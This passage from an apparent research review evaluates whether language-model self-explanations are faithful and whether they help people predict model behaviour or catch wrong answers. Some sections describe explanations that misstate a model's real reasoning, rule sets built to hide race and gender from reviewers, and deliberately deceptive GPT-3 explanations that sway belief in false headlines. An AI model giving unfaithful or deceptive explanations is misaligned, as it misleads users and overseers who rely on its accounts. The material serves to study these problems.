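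However, the method only stops the larger group from dominating the average. Within the leaking group, the whole 25-point gain could still come from explanations that only state the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) found that the score was high for sentences that merely join the question to its answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

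In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to make the observer ignore the words that give away the answer. A small model learns to guess answers from explanations alone, which reveals the words it relies on. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The observer then trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that works in only some of them. The score is the average amount by which seeing the explanation raises the observer's log-probability for the answer.

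They tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. To explain why Chuck Norris could ride a horse, for example, the human-written text states that he is a person and that people can ride horses. Such explanations scored 0.115 on average. Adding a sentence that stated the answer barely changed the score (0.119), and that sentence alone scored 0.038. The method handles leakage well, but it measures how well a text supports a given answer, not whether the text helps anyone predict what the model will do next.

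### Asking about a different question

Leakage also matters much less if the observer already knows the model's answer and has to predict its answer to a changed question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

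In one of their examples, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the related question.

The researchers had language models write ten related questions for each StrategyQA explanation, and discarded those to which crowdworkers judged that the explanation implied no answer. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer. It was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written afterwards.

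Precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

Some mismatches between an observer's prediction and the model's answer have causes other than the explanation. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, people will expect the model to answer that pigs can. But a model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. A bigger problem is that precision has no baseline. An observer who saw only the model's original answer, without the explanation, might have predicted just as well.

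### How much does the explanation add?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* supplies the missing baseline. It tested 18 models, from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs were split equally among seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In every dataset except the moral dilemmas, each pair described two real cases that differed in at most two features.

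Five models, four of which were also among the 18, acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted the second answer. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the predictors' accuracies without and with the explanation, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

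The denominator is the observer's error rate without explanations. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is $0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30$, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 90% to 93% would also score 0.30. A negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2 reached 34.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.4%. Very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, more capable models did not reliably do better. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations.

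The gain varied widely by topic, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means that predictions of its moral choices were less accurate with its stated principles than without them.

Some of the gain also reflects the predictors' weaknesses. Without explanations, they predicted far too often that the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18.2%. The two strongest predictors, which made this mistake less often, gained about 5 points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

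### When every predictor was wrong

Depending on the model, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were what the researchers call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted the wrong answer after reading it. This definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to help rather than caused the error.

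In one clear example from the moral dilemmas, a car's brakes have failed. If it goes straight, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside, and if it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that keeping the current trajectory is generally preferable to swerving into a crossing. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men in the crossing, it chose to swerve, which broke its stated principle and again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after citing a principle against actively causing harm.

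The explanation never mentioned sex, although sex was the only thing that changed. But each model answered each question only once, so in a single pair like this, the answer may have switched by chance.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

The researchers tested whether any sensible explanation of the answer would help, regardless of which model wrote it, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

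In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited a low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right when given the tested model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

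Few cases are that clear-cut. The next table gives the average normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage of a model's own explanations is statistically significant in every model family. It also appears in the Gemma models, which have no written reasoning trace to draw on, so it is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the advantage is small, because other models' explanations produced roughly nine tenths of the 11–37% gain without any access to the tested model's reasoning. The models may often have had similar reasons for the same answer, in which case an outside explanation could be accurate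 by coincidence. Either way, most of the gain is not evidence that models can report on themselves.

### People gain less than models do

All the predictors in that study were models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance.

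Models playing the same role improved far more, by about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the judges could apparently decline to guess, and explanations may have led them to guess more often as well as more accurately. Without explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one kind of question, which is worse than tossing a coin. The judge agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time, so a gain for a model is weak evidence that a person would benefit.

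Hong and Roth tested seven sets of changed questions to see whether the type of change affected the result. For three sets, language models freely wrote related questions. The other four used specific kinds of edits. The table shows how often people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly, with 100 predictions per row in each condition.

| Change to the question | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
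|---|---|---|---|
| New question by GPT-3.5 | – | 56% | 54% |
| New question by GPT-4 | – | 46% | 47% |
| New question by Llama 3.3 | – | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed assumption | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced word | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
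| Changed quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

With so few predictions per row, the differences between the gains mean little, but the baselines clearly differ. If the new question is nearly the same as the old one, people can assume that the model will repeat its answer, so an explanation adds little. An explanation doesn't help if the new question changes a condition that the explanation never mentioned. It helps most when it states a rule that applies to the new question and that the model actually follows.

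Explanations could also mislead people. Hong and Roth describe cases in which participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. In one case, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

The choice of questions also matters for models' predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank as the two records differed in more features. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4%, compared with 35.6% in the main test. A simulatability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which changes the researchers tried.

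### Can a model say what would change its answer?

A user could ask the model directly what would change its answer, instead of leaving the observer to work it out. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. Its explanation might be that the rating would have been "low risk" if his blood pressure had been 110. This is a self-generated counterfactual, the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested might be appropriate for a refused customer.

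Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simplified tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. The income task had two features, age and education, with 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers could ask a model about every combination, map its decisions, and find the smallest change to the features that would alter each one. They then asked the model for a change that would alter its decision and tested the suggestion in a new conversation.

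When the models could suggest any change, 97% of their suggestions on the income task altered the answer, but the changes were often far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, and in 46% of its answers it described the largest house the task allowed. An observer learns little about a decision from such large changes, just as a loan applicant learns almost nothing from hearing that the bank would approve the loan if they were a millionaire.

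When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models overcorrected, and only 36% of their suggestions on the income task now altered the answer. An applicant who followed such advice would often be refused again. Across all three tasks, asking for the smallest change raised the rate at which the models found it from 2.9% to 14.9%.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. The decisions were stable, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle, because o3 always picked the closest of four options. But in 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. The model wrote as if explaining another system that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate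 only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reported better results for large models on ordinary text. Ten Llama and Qwen models edited film reviews and sentence pairs from e-SNLI to reverse their own decisions. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. On e-SNLI, the largest models succeeded about 89% and 94% of the time.

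This doesn't contradict the earlier finding. The edited texts stayed fairly close to the originals, but nobody can check every possible text for a smaller edit that would have worked. In the study's sample prompt, a model changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable" and "failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable" and "pleasantly surprising". The edit reverses the verdict but doesn't show which words decided it. When the researchers told models to list the decisive words before editing, the edits usually matched people's highlights better but reversed the decision less often, so they described the models less well.

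Predicting a model's next answer requires different information from finding the point at which its answer changes. An explanation that lists age as the main risk factor helps an observer predict the model's answer for a much younger patient, but not the age at which the answer would change.

### Is a predictive explanation a faithful one?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This seems right for explanations that people can understand, but Chen and colleagues note that a list of a network's parameters would be faithful yet unreadable, so it wouldn't help an observer. An explanation can also score low on a test of this for reasons other than unfaithfulness, for example because the model answers at random or because the explanation didn't need to cover the feature that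 changed.

The reverse inference, from good predictions to faithfulness, is weaker. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carries the one would still predict its answers to simple sums accurately. Explanations written by other models also improve predictions, even though they cannot be reports of the tested model's reasoning. Hong and Roth state that their results do not show that explanations are faithful.

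How well an explanation helps an observer predict decisions also depends on which cases are tested. Suppose a bank's model decides by postcode, but its explanations always cite income. If most people in the rejected postcodes have low incomes, an observer who believes the explanations will predict most decisions correctly. To show that the explanations are false, a researcher would have to change an applicant's postcode and keep the income the same.

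## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know whether the answer is right, not what the model would say about a different case. Even an unfaithful explanation could help, because it might cite a fact the reader can look up or contain a mistake that exposes a wrong answer. Most studies of this question therefore use explanations that argue for an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Readers often don't make this distinction. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations to be at least partly an account of how it had arrived at its answers.

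### Trust is not reliance

Asking people how much they trust a model after reading its explanations would be the easiest way to study this, but a high rating would not show whether they had accepted the right answers or the wrong ones. It may not predict what they do, either. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind, and that one doesn't simply rise with the other. A person in a hurry may accept an answer they distrust, and a person who trusts the model may still check its answer because a mistake would be serious.

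Researchers therefore count decisions. Let $R$ be the share of the model's right answers that people accept, and $W$ the share of its wrong answers that they accept, which is the rate of overreliance. If the model is right with probability $p$ and each question has two possible answers, the share of correct final decisions is

$$A = pR + (1-p)(1-W).$$

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both $R$ and $W$ by ten percentage points. If the model is right half the time, the two effects cancel and $A$ stays the same. If the model is right 90% of the time, $A$ rises by eight points, although people have become no better at spotting mistakes. A persuasive explanation can therefore look informative when judged by accuracy alone. The gap $R - W$ better measures whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones, since it is zero when they accept both equally often.

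Comparing $A$ with $p$ is also useful. If people working with a model do worse than the model alone, they would have been better off accepting all of its answers. On questions with more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one.

### Explanations increase agreement

Langer's experiments in 1978 showed that people can find a reason compelling when it has almost no content, and Eiband and colleagues found in 2019 that meaningless explanations can increase trust in a computer system. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. When Si and colleagues later had people check facts with the help of a language model, its explanations increased reliance on wrong answers too. Kim and colleagues note that this study had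 only 16 people per condition.

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (about half do). Theta answered half of the questions wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The gap and the overall accuracy in the table are calculated from the acceptance rates.

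| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers is small, but the statistical analysis found no significant difference between the two effects on agreement. With explanations alone, people gave fewer correct answers than if they had always agreed with Theta, which would have made them right half the time. (They accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more likely.)

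However, people in the same experiment who saw an explanation without sources rated Theta's justification about the same for right answers (5.52 on a seven-point scale) as for wrong ones (5.51). When the answer was wrong, explanations also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%, though such a question might have exposed the mistake. Length may add to the problem. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra text did not make the answer more likely to be right.

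Users may still be better off with explanations when the AI is usually right. Theta was right only half the time, much less often than a current model would be on most everyday questions. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, explanations would have raised their accuracy from about 63% to 72%, while sources alone would have raised it to 69%. Even an explanation that is only persuasive can help someone who too often rejects good advice. But it can also lead them to accept bad advice, and in medicine or law a few such mistakes may matter more than average accuracy.

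### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources did more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. Yet people opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some said they simply found answers with sources more credible, which is a poor reason for trust if the sources are irrelevant or invented. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate.

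When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source usually still answered incorrectly. They gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. The sources may not explain this difference, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not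 show whether people were detecting mistakes or just reacting to bad writing.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, put contradictions into explanations for both right and wrong answers. For example, an explanation might correctly state that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then add that the government has banned diving there. The contradictions made the 604 participants more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement fell from 85% to 62%, while accuracy stayed at about 45%.

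Contradictions can still be a useful warning. In the earlier experiment they appeared only with wrong answers, and if that is typical of real models, people who react to them will catch more mistakes than they create. But this benefit would depend on how models tend to fail, so it would disappear if a model learned to write consistent explanations for its wrong answers.

### Arguments for and against

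A single explanation usually gives readers only the case for the model's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether it helps to give them the case against it as well. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems themselves.

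The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answers. The other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation supporting the answer, or one with arguments for and against it. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

The paper gives the precision of each group's judgements, meaning the share of accepted answers that were right. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from the precision $P$ and the share of right answers accepted:

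$$P = \frac{R}{R+W}, \quad\text{so}\quad W = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

With the answer alone, $R$ was 60.9% and $P$ was 53.3%, so $W$ was about 53%. The table gives the results for all five groups. "False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
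| Supporting explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

(The paper also reports acceptance of wrong answers directly, at 54.2% for the answer alone, 58.0% with a supporting explanation and 46.9% with arguments for and against.)

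Seeing both sides seems to have worked as intended. People who saw both sides judged 57.3% of the answers to be right, the same share as people who saw only the answer. The arguments didn't make them more trusting or suspicious overall, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Seeing the supporting explanation alone raised the share of answers people accepted to 66.0%.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and supporting explanations are persuasive without being informative and increase false trust. Of the five groups, the one that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. A supporting explanation led people to accept about five percentage points more of the wrong answers but 14 points more of the right ones, so a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong. The full trace improved accuracy as much as the two-sided explanation, which gave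 arguments for and against the answer. Judging by these figures, supporting explanations and full traces did not reduce overreliance, and only the two-sided explanation reduced it noticeably.

Even that improvement is uncertain, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers. Each percentage could be off by roughly ten points, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be chance. The improvement might also depend on who is reading. Among people who said they already knew the answer to a problem, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who read both sides. Among people who did not know how to solve a problem, those who read both sides did better, at 56.7% compared with 46.7%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the differences could also be chance, but arguments against a right answer could plausibly confuse someone who would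 otherwise have recognised it.

The experiment also shows why researchers should not rely on helpfulness ratings. People found 83.0% of the supporting explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the supporting explanations afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time. They were right in 55.8% of these judgements, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful.

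### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the same kind of explanation can be useless on one task and very useful on another. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered on their own, then saw an AI system's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

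| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| On their own | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students' accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they also saw an explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. These results combine written explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with coloured maps showing which parts of the picture had influenced another model. In a second experiment, with separate groups of 20, written explanations again did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. People who read them accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones.

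The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each of four groups of 20 students answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which had got six right and four wrong. A "corrected" answer in the table means the student rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one.

| What came with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
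|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and the group that saw them was the only one that did better than the model alone, which got six of the ten answers right. About 16 of the 24 points came from people accepting more right answers. The other eight came from correcting more wrong ones, though people still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

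The correction rate also depends on just four questions. If the explanations for two of them happened to contain obvious flaws, the result might not hold for four others. The paper gives the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, which may be a copying error. However, the overall gain in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, and it is the best result for written explanations in any of these experiments. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the gain.

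Explanations helped with logic but not with pictures. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because an LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so a reader can compare them directly, whereas with a picture puzzle the reader must first translate the explanation into shapes and positions. But the explanations for the two tasks also came from different models and probably differed in quality, so the experiments cannot isolate the reason.

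### Does an explanation make the answer cheaper to check?

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose a more general account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against the benefit. On this view, people accept wrong answers partly because checking is too much work, and an explanation helps if it makes checking easy. Fok and Weld (2024), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue similarly that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone, because most explanations don't help people verify the answer. If so, the test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to find a mistake with less work than solving the problem again.

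The LSAT result fits this well. The passage and the options are on the screen, and an explanation that points to the decisive step in an argument lets the reader check that step instead of working through every option. Explanations for Theta's answers about Brazil or human anatomy mostly cited facts that a reader could not verify without looking them up. A contradiction is an exception, since a reader can notice it from the explanation alone. The exam problems fit less well. They were hard to check, yet the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was wider with a supporting explanation than without one, although the groups were small.

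An explanation also adds little when people can easily check the answer without it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems. The students had passed a placement test and could evidently work out many of the answers themselves. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. Three small AI models did the same task without reasoning first, and they improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the working. When they could reason before judging the answer alone, they reached 85.0%, so the working seems to have replaced reasoning that the students did for themselves.

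In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, or to do more research. Everyone could check the verdict by opening two evidence documents with one click. Some people also read an explanation of the verdict or of why the system was uncertain, while the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for the system's certainty.

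| What people saw | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change which verdicts people used, but they made people much less likely to open all the evidence. This might be efficient, since the explanations quoted the documents and people who had read a good summary may have needed only one document to confirm it. People did no better or worse for having checked less, but an explanation that quotes selectively could lead them to stop checking too early. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence may have prevented overreliance, but their experiment cannot test this because every group had that access.

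An explanation can reduce effort by making an answer easier to check or by making a check seem unnecessary. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) helps separate these effects. People checked AI-generated answers against documents using the full text, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or a language model's explanation of whether the text supported the answer. With the retrieved passages, they did about as well as with the full text and worked faster. They also decided quickly with the explanations, but they relied on them too much and became less accurate, and long answers could make this worse. The passages saved people the work of finding the evidence but left them to judge it, while the explanations supplied a judgment.

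This suggests a stricter version of the hypothesis, that an explanation helps people catch mistakes when it gives them something they can check independently and could not easily have found themselves. Further results from Zhu and colleagues support this. They tried several ways of rewriting a model's justifications, using AI models as raters because human judgements were too expensive to collect at that scale. Changing the style or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence didn't help the raters catch errors, but two methods that added new information did. For mathematics, they rewrote the justification after comparing it with the model's other attempts at the problem, which exposed inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check.

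More capable models do not seem to solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues grouped answers by whether they were right or wrong and whether they were easy or hard to judge without a justification, then scored the justifications by averaging raters' accuracy across the four equally weighted groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however good the model is. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters judged their wrong answers less accurately. Some of this is expected, because strong models mostly fail on difficult questions, and separating easy answers from hard ones only roughly corrects for that.

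But the same pattern appeared within a single model during its training. On school mathematics problems, raters rejected 71.7% of the hard-to-judge wrong answers from Tulu 3.1, a small open model, after it had learned from example responses. After the model was trained further on which of two responses people prefer, raters rejected only 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this further training made all the model's justifications more fluent, including those for its wrong answers, and so removed clues the raters had been using.

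## Can explanations win trust that a model does not deserve?

People can catch some wrong answers by noticing clues in the explanations, such as contradictions. Anyone who wants a wrong answer accepted can remove those clues, and training a model to win people's approval may remove them unintentionally.

### False, selective or unfaithful

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The applicant earns 30,000 a year, missed two payments in 2019 and has paid on time ever since. The bank could mislead the applicant in three ways:

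| Explanation | What is wrong with it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "You earn only 13,000." | It is false | Check the payslips |
| "You missed two payments in 2019." | It is true but selective, because it leaves out the good record since then | Look for evidence on the other side |
| "Your income is low for a loan of this size." | It is true but unfaithful, because income did not affect the decision | Change the income and the postcode separately and rerun the model |

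The first two explanations are also unfaithful here because the model decided by postcode, but they wouldn't always be. If the model had misread 30,000 as 13,000 and refused the loan for that reason, the first explanation would be false about the applicant but faithful to the model. Checking facts exposes only false claims about the applicant, not unfaithfulness to the model.

### Hiding a feature behind others

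In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately built a model that people would reject if they understood it. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and failures to appear in court. The model used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. One of its rules classed Black men who did not pay rent as risky.

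The researchers then generated three explanations, each a list of if-then rules that closely reproduced the model's decisions. They showed each student either the model itself or one explanation, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Match with the model's decisions | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
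| Rules using race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules using none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules using the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Only 41 students took part in this stage, about ten per row, so the percentages are rough. But the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. This difference appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the rules described correlations, not causes.

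An explanation can match a model this well because features are correlated. Suppose that two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal. The model $B$ uses only $x_2$, and the explanation $E$ cites only $x_1$:

$$B(x) = 1 \text{ if } x_2 \ge 0, \qquad E(x) = 1 \text{ if } x_1 \ge 0.$$

An explanation can agree with a model on every case yet name a feature that the model ignores. In real data, a combination of permitted facts can closely stand in for race. But when Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask for rules broken down by features such as race or gender, only one of them trusted the model.

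These explanations were rules that described a whole model, chosen by an algorithm that searched for rules that fitted it. A sentence about a single decision is easier to fake, because usually nobody checks whether it fits other decisions. People probably judge prose explanations much as the students judged the model. The students' written reasons show that they mainly looked for race and gender in the rules. Someone who read a language model's reasons for refusing a loan this way would miss an influence such as religion, which Arcuschin and colleagues found the reasons seldom cite. The study can't show whether prose would raise trust as much as the rules did.

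### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on prose explanations. Each of 1,192 people rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the label "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

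One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. The table shows how deceptive feedback changed belief in headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
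| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change with a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong label did most of the damage, and the explanation added a little over 40% to it.

Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and it doesn't show that the deceptive arguments were better. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one.

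People believed false headlines less when the label did not follow from the explanation (by 0.35 points in the paper's analysis). One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the figure and the heading show a decrease. The bus tour is an example of a weak argument, since a tour would not show that anyone had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". Bad logic had no statistically significant effect on belief in true headlines.

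People who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but people seem to have rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a convincing one may have made them feel better informed. Scores on a test of how readily people question their first thought made no significant difference.

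The researchers filtered GPT-3's explanations for quality, so the experiment tested good deceptive explanations, not typical ones. They also mislabeled at least one trivia statement, counting the claim that a plane's black box is black as true when the "deceptive" explanation, that the box is bright orange, is correct. The effects reported above come from the headlines, not the trivia.

### Asking a model to defend a wrong answer

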